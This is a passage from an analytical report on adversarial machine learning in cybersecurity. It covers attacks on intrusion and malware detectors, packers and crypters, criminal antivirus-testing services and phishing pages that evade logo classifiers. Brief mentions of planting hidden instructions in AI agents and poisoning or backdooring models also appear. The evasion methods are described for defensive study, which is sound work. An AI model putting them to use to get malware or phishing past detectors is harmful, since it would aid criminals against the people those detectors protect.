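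elShehaby and Matrawy looked for more practical attacks in work published since 2022 and found three possible routes, each with a drawback. An attacker can alter traffic at random, which requires no knowledge of the detector but may make the traffic easier to detect. An attacker can also try to infer the detector's reactions from signs such as response times, but these vary with network load too. The third route is to train a substitute model, but the study of this approach that elShehaby and Matrawy examined assumed that the attacker had half of the target's training data, which they consider unrealistic.

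They also tested whether regular retraining makes a gradient-based attack less effective. They built three detectors on a public dataset of network traffic from 2018 and retrained them daily on a mixture of old and new data that contained no adversarial examples. The attacker got the model's gradients on the first day and used them on that day and the next two. The table shows the share of malicious traffic that each detector missed under PGD, calculated from the detection rates they report.

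| Detector | No attack | Current gradients | One day old | Two days old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected neural network | 0% | 49.9% | 10.4% | 13.9% |
| Convolutional neural network | 0% | 8.0% | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Linear support vector machine | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

elShehaby and Matrawy emphasise accuracy, which recovered to more than 90% for all three detectors after one retraining. The missed attacks are more informative for a defender. The fully connected network still let through more than a tenth of the malicious traffic when the attacker's information was one or two days old. The convolutional network's accuracy had dropped to 58% on the first day, but mainly because of false alarms, since the researchers had altered the harmless traffic too. An intruder would have gained much less than that figure suggests.

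The linear model's complete recovery is surprising, because a retrained model usually keeps many of the earlier model's mistakes. Three days of data and one home-made system are weak evidence for a general rule. The attacks also changed feature vectors with no check that any real traffic matched them. elShehaby and Matrawy expect retraining to do little against random changes, because these don't depend on gradients.

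Even researchers who hold this view still test with gradients. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, call white-box access to a deployed intrusion detector "highly unrealistic" but assume it as a worst case. They tried about 2,200 model configurations and found that networks with fewer layers and a reduced set of features were harder to fool. Their worst-case argument has the same gap as before, because a criminal who sends traffic five times more slowly, as in the example above, may be far outside the tested limits.

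### Success with nothing but the verdict

Unlike intrusion detectors, most antivirus products give an outsider some kind of result. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who sees only a label of "malicious" or "harmless", without a score. The attack program trains on a substitute detector, learning by trial and error which pieces of harmless code to add to an app and when to submit the app. It then attacks the real detector with at most twenty queries per app.

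They ran it against seven research detectors of Android malware with three sets of features, in 1,764 combinations of substitute and target models. On average, 78.8% of the malware evaded detection, after 7.4 queries per app. The rate was 96.6% when the substitute had the same design and features as the target, and 73.0% when the two differed in design, features and the year of their training data. Pierazzi's attack, adapted to the same conditions, reached 65.2%.

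An attacker who chose at random which code to add and when to submit succeeded 59.4% of the time. That is about as often as two published attacks that normally rely on the detector's scores (61.5% and 56.6%), and about three quarters as often as the best learned strategy. The random attacker had help, though, because earlier researchers had already collected thousands of usable pieces of code and the software excluded changes that would conflict or add nothing.

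The experiment favours the attacker in several ways. McFadden and colleagues worked out in advance how each piece of code changes the features and ran the attacks on feature vectors, so they didn't rebuild and run every altered app. Pierazzi's team did rebuild theirs and lost between a tenth and a quarter of them to crashes. The substitute and target models were trained on separate apps, but these usually came from the same dataset and were labelled by the same rule. A criminal would have to assemble a similar dataset. None of the seven detectors is a commercial product with other layers of defence behind it.

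Retraining also helped much less here than in the intrusion-detection test. Monthly updates with 400 newly labelled apps raised the detectors' average F1 score, a combined measure of missed malware and false alarms, from 26.7 to 49.8 over three years, but lowered the attack's success rate only from 93.9% to 88.5%. The two results don't contradict each other, because the domains and attacks differ. A likely explanation is that retraining makes old gradients out of date, whereas an attacker who gets fresh verdicts can keep adjusting.

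Adding adversarial examples to each monthly update reduced the success rate to 0.8%, although the attacker in that test kept using a strategy learned before the updates. McFadden and colleagues also tested what happens when attackers acquire new material. They trained detectors against half of the available pieces of code, then attacked them with a white-box version of their program. The attack succeeded 8.7% of the time when it used the same half and 91.3% of the time when it used the full collection. This is the same limit of worst-case testing described in the previous section, in a setting where every change corresponds to real code.

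Taking away the attacker's gradients and scores therefore makes much less difference than the practitioners' argument might suggest, at least for research detectors of Android malware. Taking away the verdicts has a larger effect. When McFadden and colleagues prepared the altered apps on the substitute and submitted them without any feedback from the target, success fell from 78.8% to 43.3%. Attacks without feedback are more relevant to an intrusion detector that outsiders can't query. For an antivirus product, much depends on how many verdicts an outsider can get and at what price. Many criminals may not need these attacks at all, since the Android detectors misclassified 63.8% of the malware from 2022 even without alteration.

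## How do malware authors get past detectors?

Malware authors usually wrap a program in a layer of compression or encryption, test it against copies of antivirus products, and release it once enough of them fail to detect it. They don't need access to a model or its gradients. Criminal suppliers sell both the wrapping and the testing, and official statements describe this trade in some detail. The method is cruder than most published attacks, but it closely resembles the black-box attacks in the research literature because it is also a search guided by a detector's results.

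### From a working program to a release

Suppose a criminal wants to distribute the password stealer from the earlier examples. The criminal may have written it or bought it. In *Operation Endgame* (2025), heise online describes a malware trade with specialists for every task, much like the legal software industry. The criminal then wraps the program, often with a "crypter", a tool or service that disguises malware from antivirus software, and privately tests it against many antivirus products. If too many of them detect the file, the criminal changes the wrapper and tests again, and sends victims only a version that passes. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes the same order of events in *AVCheck website used as an anti-malware detection tool deactivated* (2025).

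Security companies eventually get hold of a malicious file and block it, but the criminal can reuse the same malware in a new wrapper. This changes most of the file, including the byte patterns (signatures) that security products use to recognise known malware, while the program inside still steals passwords. When Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues wrote *When Malware is Packin’ Heat* (2020), VirusTotal, a website that checks uploaded files with dozens of antivirus engines, was analysing more than 680,000 new files a day, including old malware in new wrappers.

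A crypter is the kind of attack-generating tool that Konstantin Berlin of Sophos considered the expensive part of cybercrime. Its makers build it once and sell it to many customers.

### What a wrapper hides

A packer compresses or encrypts a finished program and attaches a short unpacking routine. When someone opens the packed file, the routine restores the original program in memory and jumps to it, so the victim's computer runs the same instructions as it would have without packing. Packing is one form of obfuscation, which means rewriting a program to make it harder to analyse while keeping its behaviour the same.

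Static analysis examines a file without running it, so a static classifier computes a packed file's features mostly from the wrapper. In the toy classifier, packing the password stealer hides the memory call and the text strings, so $x_1$ and $x_3$ become 0. The packed program looks like encrypted data, so $x_2$ is 1. The score falls from 3.5 to 1.5, below the threshold of 2, and the file passes. A harmless photo editor packed the same way also scores 1.5, whatever it scored before. If the defender lowers the threshold to 1 to catch the password stealer, the classifier will block the photo editor too.

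A defender could try to unpack the file first. General unpacking tools are usually built on the assumption that the complete program will be in memory at some point. This works for simple packers, which restore the whole program at once, but the most complex ones reveal only a fragment at a time, sometimes a single instruction. The defender could instead run the file in an isolated environment and watch what it does, which is called dynamic analysis. This takes a lot of computing power, and malware often checks whether it is running on a test machine. Recognising that a file is packed can also be difficult. Some tools look for the randomness typical of packed data, but the makers of the banking malware Zeus added selected bytes to keep measured randomness low.

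Detectors can't practically block every packed file, because software companies also pack their products to protect intellectual property and prevent licence abuse. Aghakhani and colleagues analysed a security vendor's records from 2015 to 2018 and found packing in about 75% of malicious files and up to 50% of harmless ones. An earlier study of three million downloads in 2014 found known packers in 58% of malicious and 54% of harmless files. The proportions may have changed since then. The vendor's figures are lower bounds, because detection tools miss some packers. When Aghakhani's team inspected 20 malicious files that their tools had labelled as unpacked, they found unpacking code in 18.

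### What classifiers learn from packed files

Aghakhani and colleagues tested whether a static classifier can learn anything useful from packed programs. They collected Windows programs from 2017 and discarded those whose labels were in doubt, leaving 4,396 unpacked harmless files, 12,647 packed harmless files and 33,681 packed malicious ones. They repacked these with nine widely used packers and one of their own, producing another 341,444 files. From each file they extracted 56,543 features, including header fields, imported functions, text strings and short byte sequences. The results below are for a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. Other models, including neural networks, gave similar results.

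| Training files | Test files | Harmless files flagged | Malware missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpacked harmless, packed malicious | Same kinds as in training | 2.6% | 3.8% |
| Unpacked harmless, packed malicious | Packed harmless | 23.4% | – |
| Both kinds, packed with eight packers | Both kinds, packed with a ninth (Petite) | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Both kinds, packed with eight packers | Both kinds, packed with a ninth (kkrunchy) | 83.1% | 2.5% |
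| Both kinds, packed with all nine packers | Packed files as originally collected | 7.3% | 41.8% |

The first two rows describe the same classifier. It looks accurate until the test includes packed harmless software, which it flags nine times as often as unpacked harmless software. In a more extreme test, the researchers packed the harmless training files with four of the packers and the malicious ones with the other five, then swapped the packers for the test files. Accuracy was between 0.01% and 12.57%, depending on the choice of packers, because the classifier had learned to recognise the packers and almost nothing else.

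Still, when malware and harmless software had gone through the same packer, the classifier usually labelled more than 90% of files correctly, because packers leave parts of the original file intact. UPX, for example, keeps one imported function from each library that the program uses. These remnants are weak evidence of what a program does. One of the most useful for classification was a header field that gives the size of the program's initial data. Malware had larger values than harmless software after packing with Themida but smaller values after packing with Petite, although the underlying programs came from the same collection.

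The last row of the table is the most relevant to real attackers, who often prefer custom packers. A classifier trained on all nine packers missed about 42% of the packed malware that had circulated in the wild. The team's own packer, which encrypts the entire program, left even less information for classification. Accuracy was still 72.7%, but mainly because the malware in the collection tended to be smaller than the benign programs. Without file size and randomness, and with the other features chosen from a balanced sample, accuracy fell to 50%, no better than chance.

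They also tried adding text and byte sequences that are common in harmless programs. Of 2,494 malicious files that a carefully trained classifier had caught, 2,483 got through with an average of 34 added features each. This is the same method as adding strings in the toy example, and it requires no gradient. Similarly, in 2019 another group copied strings from an online game into known malware, and a commercial product from Cylance accepted almost any malware altered this way.

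Six commercial engines on VirusTotal did no better at telling harmless packed files from malicious ones. In February 2019 the team submitted 6,000 harmless and 6,000 malicious files for each packer and looked at the engines that, according to their makers or VirusTotal, relied on machine learning and static features. Depending on the engine and the packer, these flagged between 67% and 92% of the harmless files. For the same engine and packer, the rate for malicious files was always within two percentage points of the rate for harmless ones. One engine flagged 91.1% of the harmless files packed with PELock and 91.2% of the malicious ones.

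The result suggests that packing is not always an easy way past a detector, although VirusTotal discourages using its service to compare products, and the engines have had years to improve. A criminal who used one of these well-known packers would have made most of the engines more likely to flag the file. The criminal needs a wrapper that products don't yet associate with malware, and a way to check that they don't.

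Academic work on malware detection had mostly neglected packing. Of thirty earlier papers that Aghakhani's team reviewed, ten did not mention packing or obfuscation, and another ten used only unpacked programs. Researchers also often take their training labels from VirusTotal, so harmless packed programs can enter their datasets labelled as malware.

### Packing and testing for sale

On 27 May 2025, US authorities seized four domains and a server in an operation with the Dutch and Finnish police. The U.S. Department of Justice, in *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* (2025), calls the business behind them a "crypting syndicate" and says it also offered counter-antivirus tools, which let customers check whether antivirus products detect their malware. Investigators made undercover purchases to confirm what the sites sold. According to court documents, email addresses and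 other data linked the services to known ransomware groups. The department does not name the sites, but The Hacker News (2025) identifies them as the testing service AVCheck and three crypting sites.

*Key service for malware developers taken offline* (Netherlands Police, 2025) describes AVCheck as one of the largest services for testing whether malware will be detected, and calls a good testing service essential. Criminals can't safely test malware on VirusTotal because it stores every file, as heise online points out. VirusTotal also shares files with security companies, so uploading new malware would give it to the companies trying to detect it.

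Scan4You, an earlier testing service, is much better documented. It ran from 2009 until two of its operators were arrested in 2017. Trend Micro, a security company that helped the FBI with the case, reports in *The Rise and Fall of Scan4You* (2018) that the service checked files against more than 35 antivirus engines. A single scan cost $0.15, while $30 a month bought 100,000 scans, or about 0.03 cents each. Trend Micro estimates that the service earned about $15,000 a month in 2013 and perhaps two or three times as much later. Its operators had to maintain some 40 antivirus products on virtual machines and stop them from reporting back to their makers.

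In 2018 a US court sentenced Ruslans Bondars, an operator of the counter antivirus service Scan4You, to 14 years in prison. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, in *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison* (2018), Scan4You had at least thousands of users and promised not to share their files. One customer used it to test malware that later stole about 40 million payment card numbers from US shops. Another developed Citadel, a malware toolkit that infected more than 11 million computers, and connected it directly to Scan4You through a programming interface. The court put the total loss at $20.5 billion. The department doesn't explain this figure, and the losses it gives for the two cases add up to roughly $800 million.

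Scan4You did not fully keep its promise of secrecy. It usually kept scanned files from Trend Micro, but it checked web addresses by sending them to the company's servers. Trend Micro's *Counter Antivirus Service Scan4You Operators Convicted* (2018) reports that malware authors tested their servers' addresses just before a campaign, so the company could often block an address before anyone had used it.

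When Scan4You closed, Trend Micro expected its users to move to VirusCheckMate, the only major rival still online. It saw no significant growth there, so most of them apparently stopped using public testing services. They may have stopped testing altogether or tested privately. Rove Digital, a gang that profited from fraudulent ad clicks, had run its own testing system around 2009. Trend Micro's data cover only checks of web addresses, so what the users did remains uncertain. Public testing survived as a business, and eight years after Scan4You closed, the Dutch police described AVCheck as one of the largest such services.

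### Trial and error is a black-box attack

The work of a Scan4You customer can be written in the same form as the standard evasion problem:

$$\text{find } w \in W \quad \text{such that} \quad D_1(w(z)) = D_2(w(z)) = \dots = D_k(w(z)) = 0$$

Here $z$ is the malicious program, $W$ is the set of wrappers and other changes that the author can make, and $D_j$ is 1 if product $j$ detects the changed program and 0 if it doesn't. The change can be any size. In practice, the author may care about only some of the $k$ products.

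In the simplest search, the author tries wrappers at random. If each one has a probability $p$ of passing, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$, and the average number of attempts needed is $1/p$. With $p = 1\%$, it takes 100 attempts on average. At Scan4You's prices, these would have cost $15 if bought singly, or 3 cents as part of a monthly subscription. Assuming independence is optimistic, because if the products detect something common to all of a crypter's wrappers, a hundred more attempts with the same crypter won't help.

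Random search of this kind is already a black-box attack in the academic sense, because it uses only the detector's verdicts. The random attacker in McFadden and colleagues' tests on Android malware worked in much the same way. A malware author can also do better than random search. The number of products that detect a file works as a rough score, even if each product answers only yes or no. If a change reduces detections from 20 to 12, the author can keep it and try another, and is then minimising

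$$c(w) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} D_j(w(z))$$

Changing malware and retesting it against detectors is optimisation without gradients, whether the author uses a program or does it by hand. Citadel's connection to Scan4You shows that at least one developer automated the testing, although the official statement doesn't say what the toolkit did with the results. In effect, customers of testing services were doing what Biggio had proposed on Twitter, which was to search over realistic changes.

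Published black-box attacks usually try to save queries, because the target's owner may charge for them, limit them or notice them. Scan4You's customers sent theirs to copies of the products that mostly didn't report back to their makers, and the queries were so cheap that there was no point in saving them. A file that passes these copies may still be caught on a victim's computer, where the product can contact its maker and other defences may be present. In this respect, private testing also resembles a transfer attack, in which the attacker works on a substitute for the target, though the real product's software is an unusually good substitute.

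Apruzzese and colleagues describe a 2021 contest that shows how much the rules affect the choice of method. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors, which returned a probability for each page, and using fewer queries improved a team's ranking. Four teams evaded all the detectors with all ten pages, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners said they first considered training a substitute model, which takes many queries, but after seeing the leading score they relied on their knowledge of web pages instead. The fourth team probably automated its attack. A criminal who could query the detectors freely would have had little reason to prefer the winners' method.

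### What expertise adds to the search

An expert can add to $W$, unlike a search algorithm, which can find only what is already in it. A malware contest in the same series had shown this a year earlier, and Apruzzese and colleagues use it as their fourth case study. In the first phase, teams submitted malware detectors. Each had to catch at least 90% of the malware in a hidden test set, flag no more than 1% of the harmless files and answer within five seconds. In the second phase, attackers received 50 malicious Windows programs and had to get them past the detectors without changing the programs' harmful functions. They could submit files and see the probabilities the detectors returned, but not how the detectors worked.

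Erwin Quiring and co-workers built the winning detector knowing that attackers would probe it. It combined known malware signatures, machine learning on static features, and a separate layer to counter attackers who adapt their files in response to its outputs. It stopped 77% of the malware submitted in the second phase. The winning attackers, Fabrício Ceschin and co-workers, got all 50 of their programs past every detector, including this one.

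They embedded each malicious program inside another program, in effect building another wrapper. They had noticed that this removed most of what the detectors relied on, and they stressed that simple, known techniques were enough. Aghakhani's own packer had similarly made a classifier no better than guessing, by storing the encrypted program as extra data in a new file.

The contest was easier than a real attack in some ways. The detectors returned exact probabilities, nobody updated them as the attacks came in, and the five-second limit left little time to run a file and watch it. But the difference between 77% and zero matters to any defender who judges a detector by its average result, because criminals can buy a crypter made by someone who already knows what gets through.

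### Getting in without fooling the classifier

Some attackers avoid classifiers by giving their malware a valid digital signature. Security products may trust signed programs, because a signature is supposed to show that a program comes from a known publisher. Aghakhani and colleagues mention that the ransomware LockerGoga, the sabotage program Stuxnet and the spying program Flame all got past protections this way. They give this as a reason not to solve the packing problem by exempting signed software from checks.

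An intruder with a stolen password can log in like any employee, so there may be no malicious file for a malware detector to examine. Criminals collect passwords in bulk with infostealers, programs much like the one in the toy example. In 2026 police from several countries took down the infrastructure of two of them, Amadey and StealC, for the second time. The Netherlands Police, in *Operation Endgame* (2026), report that investigators seized or shut down more than a hundred servers and domains and found over twenty million stolen logins. That figure includes every login found, whether or not anyone had used it to break in, and some of the passwords may no longer have worked.

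Infostealers have to get past whatever protects the computers they run on, but the passwords they steal may open accounts elsewhere. If an infostealer steals a work password from an employee's home computer, the employer's malware detector may never have examined the infostealer, however robust the detector's classifier is.

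## Has any real attacker been caught using adversarial machine learning?

Researchers have looked for a confirmed case of a real attacker using adversarial machine learning and have not found one. They have found many attackers who get past machine-learning detectors by simpler means, and several attacks on commercial products that turned out to have been carried out by other researchers. Criminals who can pack their malware, test it privately or log in with a stolen password have little need for adversarial machine learning, though some might use it anyway.

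### What would count as a case

A clear case needs a malicious actor, a deployed system, and an input that someone optimised against a model. The last condition is the hardest to check. An altered input counts as an adversarial example if the model was right about the original and is wrong about the altered version, however the attacker chose the change. A phisher who blurs a bank's logo because it worked last time may produce an adversarial example without knowing that a model exists. Investigators usually have only the altered page, so they can't check whether the model would have caught the original.

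Optimisation is also a matter of degree. Scan4You's customers were already running a search guided by the detectors' results. If this counts, criminals have probably used adversarial machine learning for years, at least against products that relied on machine learning. It is still unclear whether any of them do so in the narrower sense, where an algorithm uses a model's gradients, its scores or a substitute model to compute what to change.

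### A hundred evasive phishing pages

Apruzzese and colleagues made the most direct search for real attackers using adversarial machine learning. They studied phishing pages, which imitate real websites to collect passwords, in the logs of a security company's commercial detector. The detector combines several image classifiers that identify logos, compare a page's appearance with real sites and look for login forms. It gives each page a score, blocks or allows the page automatically if the score is clear, and sends uncertain cases to human analysts. Phishers never see the score. To learn the verdict, a phisher would have to subscribe to the company's product, open the page and wait to see whether the company added it to a blocklist.

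The study covered imitations of the 40 sites that phishers targeted most in July 2022. The detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages that month and was uncertain about 9,174. Two of the researchers looked through screenshots of these pages for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had 100 candidates, after about 4,600 pages. They discarded the other 98% because those pages just looked unlike anything in the training data, for example because a brand had a new logo or, like Netflix, kept changing its background.

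They then worked out what had confused the detector on each of the 100 pages. Some pages had more than one of these features.

| Feature of the page | Pages |
|---|---|
| Altered company name in the logo | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Duplicated forms or grids of images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
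| Disguised login wording, such as "Passwrd" | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

Many of these changes stop software from reading the text in an image, a trick that phishers have used for decades. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that phishers do try to evade image classifiers, with some success, but are unlikely to compute gradients to do it. The conclusion that phishers are trying to evade classifiers is itself partly a guess about their intentions, since a phisher might leave out a logo through carelessness.

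The researchers could not rule out computed attacks. An algorithm that tried many changes might also have settled on blurring, and they say the only way to be certain would be to ask the attacker. The choice of pages also made computed attacks easy to miss. A strong attack, as in Biggio and Roli's version of the evasion problem, aims for a confident wrong answer, and the detector would let such a page through without showing it to an analyst. The researchers also picked their candidates by eye, but the best-known computed attacks make changes people can't see. The study is good evidence of what phishers commonly do, but much weaker evidence that none of them compute attacks.

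### Phishing pages that research detectors missed

A later study included pages that detectors had missed altogether. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected pages from July 2021 to July 2023 listed in an industry group's phishing reports. They tested six published detectors on about 451,000 of these pages and a seventh on a smaller sample. They then reviewed 6,000 missed pages by hand, 1,000 for each of the six detectors.

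Four of the six detectors compare the logo on a page with a list of known logos. Depending on the detector, 35% to 76% of the missed pages had a visible difference from the real brand. Phishers had removed the logo, changed its colours, added text to the page, or replaced "facebook" with "FACEBOOK" in another font. But for two of the detectors, the most common visible difference was an outdated logo, which may not be an attempt at evasion. When Ji and colleagues added newer logos to the list used by one detector, Phishpedia, its detection rate for brands it knew rose from 74% to 88%, so many phishers had apparently got past it only because its list was old.

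The other missed pages had logos that closely resembled the real ones. Phishpedia recognises a logo only if its similarity score reaches 0.83, and 190 of the 206 such logos analysed scored between 0.6 and 0.83. Ji and colleagues think such results could indicate adversarial manipulation. The evidence is thin, because any logo that the detector fails to match will score below the threshold, and small differences in cropping or image quality could put a copied logo in that range. The researchers had also retrained the detectors themselves, so no phisher could have optimised a page against those exact versions. At most, an attack on a similar detector might have worked on them too.

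Their own experiments suggest why a phisher wouldn't bother with adversarial machine learning. They altered the logos on the real pages of 110 brands, gave the pages misspelled web addresses, and measured how often two of the detectors recognised them as phishing. Li and colleagues used PGD, the standard gradient-based attack, on malware features.

| Logo | Detected by PhishIntention | Detected by Phishpedia |
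|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 23.9% | 67.7% |
| Altered with PGD | 20.0% | 58.3% |
| Blurred | 9.2% | 32.2% |
| Removed | 0.8% | 11.4% |

Deleting the logo hid a page far more effectively than computing a change to it. A stronger computed attack might narrow the gap, and a page with no logo may fool fewer people, but anyone can delete a logo in seconds.

### What the incident catalogues contain

Before studying phishing, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, and found no evidence of an incident caused by adversarial examples. In August 2022 the database had more than 1,600 reports, of which two matched the keyword "evasion" and six matched "adversarial machine learning". This is a crude test, since a journalist writing about a fraud might use neither phrase, and it doesn't cover reports added since then.

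MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, with case studies, run by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE. It began in October 2020 as a joint project with Microsoft and other organisations. MITRE called it "grounded in real-world incidents", and CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* describes the case studies as real attacks on real systems. The launch announcement, Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020), made the more limited claim that Microsoft and MITRE had checked that the techniques worked against production systems. This does not show that any criminal had used them.

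In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris checked how real such cases are. They took most of their cases from ATLAS and added some well-known attacks that researchers had presented as practical. They kept eight cases after leaving out those with no other detailed source and those in which people had fooled a system without an algorithm, such as when Twitter users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages.

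| Case | What happened | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance antivirus | Text from trusted software got malware accepted | A malicious actor |
| Proofpoint spam filter | An attack on a copied model transferred to the real one | A malicious actor |
| Machine translation | Academics copied a service's model by querying it, and attacks computed on the copy transferred to the real service | A malicious actor |
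| Face-recognition hat | A printed sticker stopped a model from recognising the wearer | A malicious actor and a deployed system |
| Speaker verification | A sound played during speech made a model accept the wrong person | A malicious actor and a deployed system |
| Face-recognition data leak | A misconfigured server exposed a company's training data and code | Any attack on the model |
| Search results | Google accused Microsoft's Bing of copying its results, which Microsoft denied | An input optimised against a model |
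| Chinese tax office | Criminals used faked faces to pass an identity check | An input optimised against a model |

In the Cylance case, copied strings got known malware past a commercial antivirus product. Outsiders studied the product to find out which software it trusted, then put text from that software into the malware. They told the company, which changed the product, but a criminal could have done the same work without telling anyone. Raff and colleagues point out that this was the old trick of adding innocent words to spam, rediscovered for malware. They also consider it a case where a robust model is one of the few available remedies, because home users can install an antivirus product and examine it for as long as they like.

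The Proofpoint case is the closest match to the academic literature. Proofpoint's filter added metadata to the emails it processed, and researchers used this to train a substitute model and carry out a transfer attack on the real one. They too reported their findings. The attack covered only part of Proofpoint's detection system, so Raff and colleagues consider the risk to the whole system low. Still, this was a textbook attack on a deployed product, although it was carried out by researchers rather than criminals.

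In the Chinese case, criminals caused a loss of $77 million by fooling the face recognition system that a government tax office used to approve invoices. They stole photographs of other people and used deepfakes, realistic fake images or videos made with AI, to imitate a live person responding to the check. This attack used machine learning, but a deepfake succeeds by looking as much like the real person as possible, so it might fool a human clerk too. Raff and colleagues give no sign that the fraudsters adjusted the images to exploit errors in the office's model. They say a fingerprint check or registration in person would have prevented much of the fraud, but neither measure would fix a classifier that makes mistakes on slightly altered inputs.

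Raff and colleagues were arguing that most companies don't need robust models, and some of their objections rest on opinions about what an attacker would want. Who carried out each attack is less open to interpretation. Their audit appeared in 2025, but its cases seem to date from 2021 or earlier, and ATLAS has grown considerably since then. MITRE (2021) counted 15 case studies in October 2021. *MITRE ATLAS*, an unsigned guide, mentions a case from early 2026 whose number implies a total of at least 51, if the numbering has no gaps.

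Many of the recent additions concern AI agents, which are language models that can use tools and act on a user's behalf. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists one new case study for October 2025, along with techniques that include collecting passwords from an agent's settings, planting hidden instructions, and making an agent send out data through its tools. The early 2026 case is about exposed control interfaces of OpenClaw, an agent program. An attacker who can reach one does not need to compute anything. ATLAS now also lets readers filter techniques by maturity, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Secure AI v2 release* (2026), which should make it easier to tell emerging threats from established ones.

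### How much the silence proves

The lack of a confirmed case is limited evidence that there have been none, because people are unlikely to notice one. When a detector confidently accepts a malicious file, nobody has a reason to look at it. If the victim later reports a theft, investigators may find the file without asking why the detector accepted it. Those who do ask may be unable to tell whether the attacker computed the change that fooled the detector or guessed it. Apruzzese and colleagues hope that digital forensics will eventually help with this. Security companies also have little commercial reason to publicise their detectors' failures.

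A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose criminals carry out $N$ computed attacks. Defenders notice a fraction $d$ of them, recognise a fraction $r$ of those as computed, and publish a fraction $p$ of the ones they recognise. The expected number of public cases is then

$$E = N\,d\,r\,p$$

and the chance that there are none is about $e^{-E}$, if each attack comes to light independently of the others. Let $d$ be 10%, and $r$ and $p$ 5% each. A thousand attacks would lead to 0.25 public cases on average, with a 78% chance of none at all. A hundred thousand attacks would lead to 25, and the chance of none would be practically zero.

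These fractions are invented, and attacks made with the same tool would probably be discovered together or not at all. Still, the lack of reported cases is better evidence against mass use than against occasional use by a few skilled groups, and those groups may be the ones to worry about. Raff and colleagues think governments and banks are at special risk, because hostile states have the resources to try many methods at once and a successful attack on a bank pays well.

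The police cases against crypting and testing services show what criminals were paying for, even when no defender noticed an attack. The official accounts leave out most technical details, though, so a few customers may have had more advanced tools.

### The forecast of 30%

Apruzzese and colleagues cite a forecast by Gartner, a market research company, that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would use poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples. That version was surely wrong, because almost a third of all cyberattacks would have had to target machine learning. But Microsoft quotes a narrower version, published in October 2019, that refers to 30% of "all AI cyberattacks". If this means attacks on AI systems, the forecast could have come true with only a few cases, such as three out of ten. Nobody can say whether it did without a count of such attacks.

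Microsoft quoted it to support its own claim that attacks on commercial machine-learning systems had increased notably over four years. One of Microsoft's examples was the first entry in CVE, the public register of software flaws, for a machine-learning component of a commercial product. But a CVE entry records that someone found a flaw, and that person may well be a researcher, as with Cylance and Proofpoint. In January 2023, just after the forecast period ended, Microsoft's *Six Security Considerations for Machine Learning Solutions* (2023) described attacks on machine learning as "not common today", though it expected this to change.

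Companies now often report attacks that involve AI. Gartner (2025) surveyed 302 security leaders between March and May of that year, and 62% said their organisation had experienced a deepfake attack in the previous twelve months. An attack through the prompt of an AI application (the text a user gives it) was reported by 32%, and some organisations may have reported both. Neither attack requires an input computed against a model, since a deepfake only has to look or sound like a real person and a malicious prompt can be a sentence that someone typed.

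## What do practitioners report about access, attacks and priorities?

Incident catalogues contain only attacks that somebody noticed and published, so several teams have questioned practitioners. Practitioners report that few companies let outsiders see a model's weights, which supports the complaint that white-box attacks are unrealistic. But about a third of companies let anyone send queries, which is enough for many black-box attacks. The answers on attacks and priorities are harder to interpret, because someone who isn't worried about evasion attacks may have weighed the risk or may never have heard of them.

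### What outsiders can reach

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) mainly examines whether real systems give attackers the access that research papers assume. It reports a survey of 271 people who work with AI models, recruited between April and July 2023 through personal contacts, LinkedIn and online communities. The survey excluded anyone who worked only with products like ChatGPT. Just over half of the participants had models in production. Each participant chose one project and answered questions about what third parties could do with it, such as reading the training data or the model's weights, submitting inputs and seeing outputs.

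A white-box evasion attack needs the weights and a way to submit inputs. Only 4.1% of participants reported that outsiders had both. The share rose to 34.6% when Grosse and colleagues dropped the requirement to know the model. In the most common arrangement (32.8%), outsiders could only submit inputs and see outputs. In the next most common (25.1%), they had no access. Another 7.4% of participants reported systems that accept outside inputs without showing the result, much as intrusion detectors do. These percentages are of all 271 participants, a quarter of whom skipped at least one of the questions.

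Grosse and colleagues did the same for six types of attack.

| Attack | Aim | What an outsider needs | Participants whose systems allow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Make the model less accurate | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Plant a trigger that forces a chosen answer | Training data and queries | 4.7% |
| Evasion, white-box | Get a wrong answer for an altered input | Weights and queries | 4.1% |
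| Evasion, black-box | The same | Queries | 34.6% |
| Model stealing | Copy the model | Queries and outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | Learn whether a record was in the training data | Queries and outputs | 37.3% |
| Attribute inference | Learn a general property of the training data | Weights | 4.8% |

They conclude that all six attacks remain applicable in practice. This standard is modest, because an attack counts as applicable if some participants' systems offer the access it needs, whether or not anyone has tried it or would succeed. In 4.1% of cases, outsiders could access the model itself, so they would have no need to steal it through queries.

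The figure for poisoning is probably too low, since an attacker can also plant data where a company collects it. Among participants whose training data was closed to outsiders, more than half used some public data, and about one in six got more than half of their data from public sources. Nearly half of all participants also fine-tuned models trained by others, so an attacker might tamper with one of those models instead.

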